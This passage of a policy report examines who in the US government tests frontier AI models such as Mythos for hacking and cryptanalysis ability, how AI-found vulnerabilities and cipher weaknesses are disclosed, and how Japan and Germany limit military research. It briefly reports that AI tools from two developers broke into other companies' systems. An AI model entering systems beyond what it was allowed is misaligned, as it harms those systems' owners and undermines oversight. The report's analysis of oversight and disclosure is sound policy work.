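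There is some evidence that CISA's wait for Mythos mattered. An anonymous source told CPO Magazine that a CISA team scanning government software with the model soon found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. Many of them were presumably there in April. No source documents an attack that CISA would have prevented if it had received the model then, and it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaws in the meantime.

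The NSA had the opposite experience. On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, reports that the company abruptly disabled both. Some users of the older Mythos Preview kept access, including American security firms but not a European agency, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

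Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* says that this "could" disrupt some of the agency's work, but gives no example of harm. The NSA may still have been able to use earlier versions, and the administration later lifted the restrictions. The agency lost access because another part of the government made a rule about foreigners, and a private company responded by switching the model off. There is no sign that anyone meant to take the model away from the NSA, and no civil agency had withheld anything from it.

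Much of the public alarm at the time came from a misunderstanding. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. An American official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. The NSA's own testers had used Mythos in an authorised exercise to look for weaknesses in internal networks. The official said the testers had got access through Project Glasswing and had since lost it.

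### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The departments finished the testing scheme in early August. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House went over the scheme with companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left out researchers, allied governments and the public.

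The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the advocacy group Protect Democracy was involved in a lawsuit against federal agencies over the scheme. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports the group's allegation that the secrecy could hide corruption. The secrecy also prevents outside scientists from judging whether the tests are any good, and companies that have not joined from knowing what they would be joining.

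The White House told developers that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models are the hardest for a government to control after release, because the developer cannot take back the copies. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only after its release.

Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He said there were many conversations with the leading AI companies but would not name any. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cautions that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through a company's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or borrow one to test a classified network. Kosiba's remarks did not show that any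 company had yet handed over an unreleased model under the June order.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. There is no documented case so far of anyone altering a result, but an informal arrangement would make that hard to detect, particularly while the centre publishes so little about American models.

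The NSA kept building its own ties with AI companies. On 8 December, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was working with them against foreign spies. Journalists had reported earlier that week that the NSA had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, but the agency did not say whether it had. Such a request would have a precedent in the 1970s, when the NSA tried to influence what the NSF's cryptographers published.

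### The case for the intelligence agencies

People who want the NSA or another intelligence agency to lead the testing point first to what it knows. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common router. A civil tester can confirm that the flaw is real. The NSA may also know that a foreign spy service has been using the same flaw for a year, or that the router is installed in a missile base. The NSA also employs people who break into networks for a living, so it can judge whether a model does something new or just does a routine job faster.

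The NSA can also test models on real targets that civil staff can't, and scores on artificial tests are a poor substitute for this. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA has used versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and has assessed how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

In May, Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that the NSA should have early access to advanced AI models. He said the agency has the government's "real computational brains" and that it would be "insane" not to give it the most capable hacking tools. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, he also said that Commerce should have a role and that the government should be cultivating its relationship with Anthropic. His argument for access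 is a weaker claim than saying the NSA should decide how everyone else tests the models.

Uren also thinks a centre run by the intelligence agencies makes a lot of sense for cybersecurity, but that the agencies should not control the whole process, because the NSA is not the government's main source of expertise on germs and nerve agents.

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting and applying the standard. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because a water company, for example, currently cannot know what would qualify it for early access to a model.

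Another conflict of interest is that the NSA wants to use these models as well as judge them. A low threshold would make more of them "covered", so more companies would be asked for early access. Outsiders cannot check whether this has influenced the threshold, just as they could not check the NSA's reasons for changing DES in the 1970s.

### The case for a civil centre

Commerce officials argued in May that companies would stop cooperating if testing moved to the intelligence agencies. They also thought other countries would start to see American safety tests as a weapon. A company that sells to German hospitals might well prefer to say that a standards laboratory had tested its model, rather than an intelligence agency. CAISI had agreements with five leading developers and years of experience running the tests, while a new intelligence centre would have had to start from nothing.

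The events of 2026 only partly support the argument about trust. Anthropic let the NSA use Mythos while it was fighting the Defense Department in court, and other developers were talking to the NSA by August. Companies are evidently willing to deal with an intelligence agency, at least when its goodwill matters to them. But those companies could also deal with a civil centre, CAISI, and a customer who uses a model is different from an inspector who can ask about its design. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the new scheme may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Nobody has tested whether they would answer such questions as freely without CAISI.

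A civil centre can also publish its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June after reading that CAISI had to stop. He said that open findings help other researchers, and he praised CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A business considering a DeepSeek model could read those reports and choose another, which it could not have done if the NSA had found the same weaknesses and classified them.

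Budd called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and asked the administration to let it work with CAISI, with CAISI publishing "to the extent possible". That qualification matters because a detailed report on how an unreleased model breaks into a power station's network could help an attacker. Reports on public models carry less risk, since attackers can test those models themselves.

Security officials reply that a model able to find thousands of unknown flaws is too dangerous for a standards body to judge. CAISI's small size partly supports this argument, and even people who want civil testing think the centre is too weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version inside Commerce, with its own high-security computers. Without these, a civil centre has to borrow secure facilities from the defence side or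 rely on the company's, and a foreign spy would have good reason to attack it.

A civil centre is not automatically independent, either. CAISI lost its announcement, two directors and some of its freedom to publish within a few months. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. Moving the tests to another agency would not restore that trust.

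On balance, the case for the NSA and CAISI sharing the work is stronger than the case for giving it all to either one. The NSA is better at judging hacking, while CAISI covers more kinds of danger and can tell the public about them. The June order gives the NSA the job of judging hacking but does little to secure CAISI's broader, public role. It does not mention CAISI, which the White House can quieten with a phone call. TRAINS already gives the two a way to exchange results, and strengthening it would cost far less than building a new intelligence centre.

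### How Britain divides the work

Britain also put its testing in a civil body, the AI Security Institute, which belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. When ministers changed the name, they said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. They also gave it a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office.

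The British institute therefore does roughly what Himes and Budd want an American body to do, with about eight times CAISI's funding. The institute may be able to do this partly because GCHQ already had a branch whose job was to advise companies and the public. Civil testers could work with that branch without companies thinking they were handing their models to spies. The NSA gives similar advice, but in the United States much of that job belongs to CISA, which did not have access to Mythos in April.

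Britain's example shows that a civil institute can have formal partners in defence and intelligence and still get access to companies' models. It is weaker evidence that findings reach those partners in time, because nobody publishes what the institute tells GCHQ or how quickly. The British government kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades, and it is unlikely to be more forthcoming about AI.

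The institute also depends on foreign companies, since most of the leading models are American. It has tested some of them jointly with its American counterpart before release. As worded, however, the American directive of 12 June barred all foreigners, including British testers, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An institute without access to a model may have no findings to share with its own defence ministry, even if they have excellent relations.

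## Software flaws and broken ciphers found by AI

CISA and the NSA both want AI models that can find flaws in software, but they may want to do opposite things with the flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to copy passwords from a server. A patch is an update that removes it. Disclosure means revealing the flaw, usually first to the software's maker, who can write a patch, and later to the public. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so called because the maker has had no days to fix it.

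Suppose a government tester finds a zero-day in a router that both American hospitals and a foreign navy use. CISA would want the maker to patch it. An intelligence service might prefer to keep the flaw secret, because it could use the flaw to break into the navy's network until the navy installed a patch. But while the flaw stays secret, anyone else who finds it can attack the hospitals.

### How the US government decides

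Since 2010 the American government has had a procedure for such cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. ("Equities" is official jargon for agencies' interests.) It covers flaws that agencies, their contractors or foreign partner governments find. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it.
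2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five to say whether the decision would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to carry it out. If the board keeps the flaw, it looks at the case again a year later, or within a day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using it.

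When nobody objects, these deadlines add up to 13 business days.

Several civil departments have a vote. Threatpost, a security news site, lists Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury alongside Defense, Justice, the CIA and the FBI. EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) adds the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If the FBI counts as part of Justice and the NSA as part of Defense, civil bodies hold six of the ten seats. That doesn't guarantee a majority for patching, because the Energy Department also builds nuclear weapons and the State Department has its own intelligence bureau. NIST and CISA are represented only through their parent departments, and NSF and NASA have no seat. Other agencies may join when a flaw affects them.

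The 2017 charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, favours disclosing a flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The board weighs network defence, the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations, and the effects on American companies and relations with other countries. It can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

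*White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* points out that companies have no seat on the board. The board therefore has to judge the danger of a flaw without the maker's help, though even the maker might not know how dangerous it is. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that software companies struggle to gauge such risks because other firms build their code into medical devices and bank machines.

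Some flaws never reach the board. If an agency buys a flaw under a nondisclosure agreement, or gets one from a foreign government under certain agreements, it has to report only that it has left a flaw out. The original charter also exempted flaws found in open, unclassified research paid for by the government, but someone still had to notify the secretariat, which told the other members. A civil agency's finding could therefore reach the NSA even when the board had nothing to decide.

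### The only published figures

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 software flaws were disclosed in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), and agencies had submitted the other 10 in earlier years. The appendix does not give the number of flaws that the review board kept secret, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 the software makers later patched.

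Officials used to say that the process led to disclosure more than 90% of the time. If that was true of the new flaws in 2023, the board considered about 32 (29 ÷ 0.9) and kept about three. At that rate, the ten older flaws it released would have taken more than three years to build up, so either the board had kept more in earlier years or some of the ten had been secret for a long time. A 2017 study by the think tank RAND found that one set of zero-days generally lasted seven years or more.

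An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, complained that the public cannot tell how often agencies that hack outvote agencies that defend. Only the duty to report to Congress is law. The rest is policy, which a president can change. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day that the default could easily shift from disclosing flaws to keeping them secret.

### More flaws, and less time to keep them secret

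The board disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, fewer than one a week. AI models can find flaws much faster. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company tried it on, and that people now struggle to check and repair flaws as quickly as models find them. If agencies submitted 2,000 flaws a year and the board spent just 15 minutes on each, its members would need 500 hours, about a quarter of their working year.

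AI also weakens the argument for keeping a flaw secret, because rivals with similar models are more likely to find it too. The RAND study estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within two years is about 11% (1 − 0.943²). If AI raised the yearly rate to 30%, an invented figure, the chance would be 51% (1 − 0.7²). Reviewing the stockpile once a year made some sense at 5.7% but would be much too slow at 30%.

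If AI also supplies an intelligence service with new flaws to replace the ones it loses, each flaw becomes less valuable to the service, which is another reason to disclose them. A serious difficulty with disclosing every flaw is that somebody has to write the patches. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code inside commercial products, and a thousand accurate reports in one week could overwhelm them.

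### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 tried to deal with the volume of flaws by creating a clearinghouse, a central office that receives reports of flaws and passes them to people who can fix them. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) summarises the clearinghouse's duties as coordinating the search for flaws, confirming that reported flaws are real, and deciding which patches are most urgent. Coordination should keep ten banks from each paying to scan the same program while another program goes unscanned.

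The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. Its members include open-source groups and companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages the clearinghouse, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department. It also reports that officials worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on a platform for outside reports. A White House official said the clearinghouse would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, and that the scale of discovery was already unprecedented.

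Gold Eagle had started taking in and ranking reports by the time it launched. The announcement gives no numbers, and there seems to be no public count of the flaws it had handled by late 2026. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that existing channels might work for many AI threats, which may be familiar attacks carried out with new tools.

The announcement also leaves open whether the NSA may use a reported flaw before the software's maker has patched it. The 2017 charter applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of an unknown flaw, which on a plain reading includes knowledge from a company's report. A firm that expected its report to be used in a hacking operation would have a good reason to report directly to the software's maker instead. A published promise to use Gold Eagle's reports only for repair would remove that reason, though the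 NSA would give up a few flaws it might have wanted to keep.

### CISA's scans of government code

Three unnamed people told Reuters that CISA is using Mythos to search the government's software for flaws that foreign spies or criminals could use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). Stanciuc notes that almost nothing about the work is on the record. CISA has not said how many flaws it has found.

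Agencies can agree most easily about flaws in software that only the US government uses. No foreign navy runs a program that exists only inside an American tax office, so an intelligence service gains nothing by keeping its flaws secret. The government also owns the code and can repair it without waiting for a company. However, government programs often contain open-source components that foreign governments use too. If CISA finds a flaw in one of those, the equities process should apply, and the NSA may argue for keeping the flaw secret.

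### Whom to tell about a weak cipher

A weakness in a cipher is harder to repair than most software flaws. Most software flaws are mistakes in a single program, and its maker can often correct them within days. If the mathematics of a cipher is weak, every product that uses it has the same weakness, even if the product uses it correctly. There is no single maker to tell, and replacing a cipher in browsers, bank cards and satellites can take years.

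Nor can a new cipher protect messages that someone has already recorded. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple sum. Let x be the number of years a message has to stay secret, y the years needed to replace the cipher, and z the years until someone can break it. If

x + y > z

some messages will become readable too early. Suppose medical records have to stay private for ten years, the replacement takes four, and a practical attack is eight years away. A record sent just before the replacement is finished will become readable four years later, six years too soon. An early warning helps by shortening y, even if it doesn't explain the attack.

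No single law says whom the discoverer of a weak cipher must tell. In practice it depends on who they are:

- **A university team** normally has other experts check the result, then tells the cipher's designers and the body that maintains the standard, which for American government ciphers is NIST. It gives major software makers time to prepare, and then publishes. A team with an NSF grant also has its usual duty to warn NSF.
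- **A company** can follow the same order. Federal law does not generally require it to tell the government, but the leading AI companies have done so before publishing.
- **A civil agency** has to tell the NSA if the weakness is in a cryptographic function that the NSA has approved. Under the 2017 charter, the NSA then takes responsibility for the flaw and submits it to the equities process. The NSA has approved AES, the world's most widely used cipher for bulk data, for classified information, so a serious weakness in AES would go this way.

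The rule for civil agencies makes sense because the NSA has most of the government's expertise and has to protect its own networks. But the rule also gives the first decision about a broken cipher to the agency with the strongest motive to keep it secret. The civil departments' votes on the board are the main check on this.

### The results of July 2026

The first big AI results were disclosed in roughly the order expected of a company. On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview had developed with little human help for about $100,000 each.

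One weakness Mythos found was in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review before Mythos found the weakness in about 60 hours. The expected work needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long for the same security, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

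Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry, and informed NIST's public mailing list on the day of publication. The designers, who include Léo Ducas of Leiden University (*AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), had helped verify the attack. They withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

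The other attack targeted a weakened form of AES that scrambles data seven times instead of ten. It was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks of its kind but still far too slow to use, and it did not threaten the full cipher. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) judged the HAWK result much more important, although it relied on known mathematics that nobody had applied thoroughly enough.

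The AES result also showed why a discoverer might delay telling anyone. Mythos found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. If a company reports every plausible attack immediately, it will send NIST many false alarms, but if it checks everything first, a real weakness may go unreported for weeks. A sensible compromise would be a private warning, clearly marked as provisional, when the cipher is already in wide use.

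Other countries can do similar work. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reproduces the summary of CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, broke between 65% and 86% of the ciphers with known practical attacks. Each also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength designs with no known practical attack. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an American company that keeps a weakness secret cannot assume it will stay secret for long.

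### The warning of December 2026

In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke a cipher that people used. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office had publicly warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA was concerned that adversaries were already collecting data to decrypt later. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum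 cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA listed several methods to remove but did not say that anyone had broken them, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, a public-key method that protects web browsing, messages and banking apps. The weakness affects only a weaker version of the method. Anthropic had reportedly known about it since at least October and OpenAI had reproduced the result in November, so at least a month passed before the public warning.

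| Result | Does it affect systems in use? | Whom the companies told before the public |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No, it was only a proposal | The designers, the US government and industry |
| Weakened AES, July | No | Academics, the US government and industry |
| Lattice methods, November | Not in practice | Outside cryptographers and the US government |
| Internet cryptography, December | Yes, but with no immediate threat | The US government |

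The November result, also Anthropic's, reduced confidence in the type of mathematics behind some post-quantum ciphers. The December discovery, unlike the July and November results, was announced without its details. Withholding them gives attackers less help, but it also means that a hospital with old equipment cannot tell from the warning whether its systems are vulnerable, and outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the problem is. The companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, while a June executive order gave federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

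In this case, private companies gave the defence side a breakthrough before civil scientists learned of it. NIST maintains the American standards for elliptic curves but did not sign the December warning. Someone may still have told NIST, since the companies say only that they informed the government.

### NIST, the NSA and the Dual_EC affair

NIST sets cryptographic standards for unclassified federal systems, and many companies and foreign governments adopt them. The NSA sets the rules for classified and military systems. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which has far more cryptographers, so NIST has to rely on advice from an agency that also breaks codes.

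That arrangement failed badly with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. Computers use these generators to make secret keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however strong the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted. The next year two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose certain fixed numbers in the design could have kept a matching secret that let them predict its output. The NSA had supplied those numbers, but NIST left the generator in the standard.

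In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness in the Dual_EC random number generator. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it formally withdrew the generator in 2015. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The NSA has never publicly said that it planted the weakness, though its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual_EC once researchers raised concerns about it.

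If the reports are right, the NSA, a defence body, hid a flaw from NIST, the civil agency it was supposed to advise. NIST could have acted on the published warning in 2007, but it lacked the staff and perhaps the confidence to overrule the NSA. In 2014 an outside panel that included Ron Rivest told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to seek the NSA's advice without deferring to it. In 2016 NIST adopted rules requiring it to seek public comment on its drafts and be more open about the NSA's contributions.

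NIST chose its post-quantum standards through an open competition in which researchers around the world attacked one another's designs. This was a return to much the same process it had used to choose AES. Wash100's *NSA Issues Advisory on Future Quantum-Resistant Algorithm Requirements* reports that the NSA then based its list for classified networks on NIST's selections. This is somewhat reassuring, because a hidden flaw would endanger the NSA's own secrets too. Not everyone was satisfied, and the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA during the competition.

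HAWK's withdrawal suggests that open competitions work, since an outsider found the flaw before anyone relied on the design. But by December 2026 the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, including security clearances for staff, according to a Reuters report that Tangermann cites. The NSA denied slowing technology down and said it was working with the companies on defence. Clearances would let the agency explain its concerns to researchers, which it could not do in the 1970s. Clearances could also keep the next attack on a proposed standard off NIST's public mailing list. HAWK's designers, who work partly in the Netherlands, would then have trouble getting permission to read about such an attack.

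## Civil-only research in Japan, Germany and the EU, and military–civil fusion in China

Many universities in Japan and Germany have publicly chosen to stay out of military research. The European Union's main research programme pays for civil projects. By contrast, China's official policy is to combine civil and military research.

A defence ministry that is openly refused help knows what it is missing and can still read the published papers. But it loses the scientists' advice on which experiments failed, the few months' work they might have done to make a laboratory program run on a drone, and the chance to suggest what they should study next.

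### The case for refusing

The fullest official argument for refusal is the Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017). The Council, which represents the country's scientists, began with remorse for their part in the Second World War. Doctors and scientists in the army's Unit 731, for example, killed prisoners in germ-weapon experiments. The Council argued more broadly that scientists need some distance from governments, which have often restricted research or mobilised it for their own ends.

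Its second reason was academic freedom. Scientists need to be free to publish, and the Council feared that a defence sponsor would steer the research and demand secrecy, perhaps even after the project had ended. Universities also have to stay open to foreign students and staff, whom secret work would often exclude.

The Council also warned that others may turn research into weapons against the wishes of the scientists who did it. Since scientists can do little about this afterwards, the Council wanted universities to examine funding sources carefully before the work began.

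One weakness of this last argument is that civil funding does not keep a published result away from the military, and the Council wanted all results published. A face-recognition method funded by a health ministry can guide a weapon as well as one funded by a defence ministry. Refusal does more to slow weapons work that needs the scientists' continuing help, because an army cannot get their experience from published papers.

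Opponents also argue that a democracy has a right to defend itself and needs good science to do it, an argument that gained force in Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A university-wide ban also overrides scientists who want to help with defence, so academic freedom is a better argument for letting individuals refuse military work than for a rule that binds all their colleagues.

### Japan's three statements

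The Council, founded in 1949, declared in 1950 that scientists would never take part in research for war. It renewed the pledge in 1967, after news that the American military had given the Physical Society of Japan money for a conference, according to The Japan Times (2017).

The 2017 statement responded to a fund the defence ministry had set up two years earlier for basic research with possible defence uses. The Council affirmed its earlier pledges and complained that defence officials, rather than outside experts, oversaw the projects while they were running. It did not forbid anyone to apply, but it asked each university to set up its own review of proposals that might serve military research. It also asked the government to spend more on civil science.

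The ministry's rules address some of these complaints. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) reports that the ministry promises not to restrict publication, give researchers secrets, classify their results or let its programme officers interfere. The ministry's acquisition agency (2026) says in its guide for 2026 applicants that outside experts choose the projects. However, the ministry still chooses the topics, and its promises about current grants do not bind future governments.

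The promise not to share secrets also has a drawback for the ministry. Like NSF's grantees, researchers who never learn what the armed forces are struggling with will find it harder to recognise a result the military could use.

### What the fund's application numbers show

The common account is that the 2017 statement frightened universities away. Asia Education Review, for example, treats the statement as the reason that only about ten universities a year applied from 2018. Japan's defence ministry (2025) has published the number of applications for each year up to 2025, and J-CAST News (2026) reported the 2026 figures:

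| Fiscal year | From universities | From companies and public institutes | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 51 | 53% |
| 2016 | 23 | 21 | 52% |
| 2017 | 22 | 82 | 21% |
| 2019 | 9 | 92 | 9% |
| 2022 | 11 | 91 | 11% |
| 2024 | 44 | 159 | 22% |
| 2025 | 123 | 217 | 36% |
| 2026 | 291 | 269 | 52% |

The largest early fall in university applications, from 58 to 23, came a year before the statement. Applications from everyone else fell by almost exactly the same proportion, so the fall was not specific to universities. The fund had only ¥300 million to give in 2015, and many of the 109 applicants may have decided that applying again was not worth the effort.

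The better evidence for the statement's influence is a rise that did not happen. In 2017 the budget jumped from ¥600 million to ¥11 billion. Applications from companies and public institutes nearly quadrupled, while those from universities stayed flat. Had universities responded to the money as the others did, they would have sent in about

23 × (82 ÷ 21) ≈ 90

applications instead of 22. The statement cannot take the credit or blame for all 68 missing applications. The fund now offered grants of up to ¥2 billion over five years, which probably suited companies that build hardware. Some universities had also been debating the fund before the Council spoke. But university applications then fell to nine by 2019 while the budget stayed near ¥10 billion, which fits the view that the statement and the reviews it encouraged put people off.

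Applications from public research institutes rose from 11 in 2016 to 40 in 2020, while universities were staying away. These institutes are civil agencies, and the Council's statement covered them too, so the refusal in Japan came mainly from universities.

### Why universities came back

In July 2022 the Council said it was unrealistic to draw a clear line around dual-use technology. Asia Education Review describes this as a reversal that in effect approved dual-use research. That is probably too strong, because the Council could accept that the line is hard to draw without endorsing military work. University applications rose only from 11 to 23 the next year, and the big increases came in 2025 and 2026.

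Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure and an unstable world, which have softened the old anti-war stance. The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed. The application numbers can't distinguish changed attitudes from a shortage of money, because researchers who still dislike military work may apply if they need the funding.

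The ministry also added medicine to the fund's topics in 2026, including the treatment of wounds and post-traumatic stress. This opened the fund to researchers who might never have applied to work on missiles. The change cannot explain the whole increase, since university applications had already nearly tripled in 2025. AI was listed first among the 23 draft topics for 2026, but the published totals do not show how many applicants proposed AI projects.

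The ministry selected 47 of the 560 proposals for funding. Universities submitted 291 proposals and won 30 awards. Both were records for universities, according to Akahata (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, which called on the government to stop deceiving researchers into military work. The 30 projects are at 19 of Japan's roughly 800 universities.

### How the defence ministry finds civil research anyway

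The defence ministry learns about much more civil research through other ministries' budget planning than through the fund, although the fund gets most of the attention. While other ministries draft their research budgets, defence officials tell them which technologies matter most to the armed forces, and the two sides agree on a list of existing civil projects that fit. The civil ministry runs each project as before, then discusses the results with the defence ministry, which looks for work it can develop further.

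Japan's Cabinet Secretariat lists 281 such projects for fiscal 2026, worth ¥514.4 billion, about 45 times the defence fund's 2025 budget. The economy ministry runs 100 of them and the education ministry 54, and the health, farming and environment ministries also take part. Thirty-nine projects are in information processing, including AI that helps people understand what is happening around them, and another 19 are on unmanned and autonomous machines.

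A scientist who would never apply to the defence fund could therefore still be working on a project whose results the defence ministry learns about.

The list includes projects that might help the armed forces, but not the number of results they have used. Officials also choose the projects in advance, based on what they expect the research to find. An unexpected result like the lethal mousepox virus, if it came from a project outside the list, could not reach the defence ministry this way.

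In July 2026 the Japanese government adopted a strategy to build the foundations for defence-related research at universities and national institutes, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026). By fiscal 2030 it plans to open research centres outside universities where scientists from different institutions can work together. Putting the centres off campus might let professors do defence work without their universities having to drop their objections to it.

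### The Science Council's new legal status

On 1 October 2026 the Council stopped being part of the government and became a separate public corporation. Mamoru Mitsuishi, its president at the time, explained that it would have 250 members instead of 210 and choose them itself. Until then the prime minister had appointed the members, and in 2020 Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the Council's nominees. Parliament's lower house later told the government to account for the refusal.

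The Council lost some protection in return. The state used to cover its costs, but now gives it whatever subsidy the government considers necessary. The Council must write activity plans and assess its own work. Auditors and a government evaluation committee oversee the Council. Japan Press Weekly (2025), which is linked to the Japanese Communist Party, reported that six former presidents had called on the government to protect the Council's independence. Two of them, Takashi Onishi and Juichi Yamagiwa, had sat on the committee behind the 2017 statement.

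It is unclear whether the new Council will be more willing to accept military research. Its first president, Kazuto Kato, promised before his election to defend its independence, according to Akahata's report of the meeting. The change came too late to explain the surge in applications to the defence fund.

### Germany's civil clauses

In Germany, universities themselves refuse military research, usually through a "civil clause", a commitment in their charter or other rules to do research only for civil or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986. Roughly 70 German universities and colleges now have one, though the number depends on whether it includes vague mission statements about peace.

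The clauses vary widely. Strict ones require the university to reject military contracts, and some universities have a committee to judge doubtful cases. Looser ones set only the general goal that research should serve peace, which is compatible with supporting NATO. Some German states have put similar language into their higher education laws.

A civil clause governs what the university agrees to do, but the German armed forces can still read a paper on image recognition and hire a company to build on it. Civil clauses also haven't always kept military money out. In 2013 the German news organisations NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that at least 22 universities and institutes had accepted American defence funding since 2000, some of them despite a civil clause.

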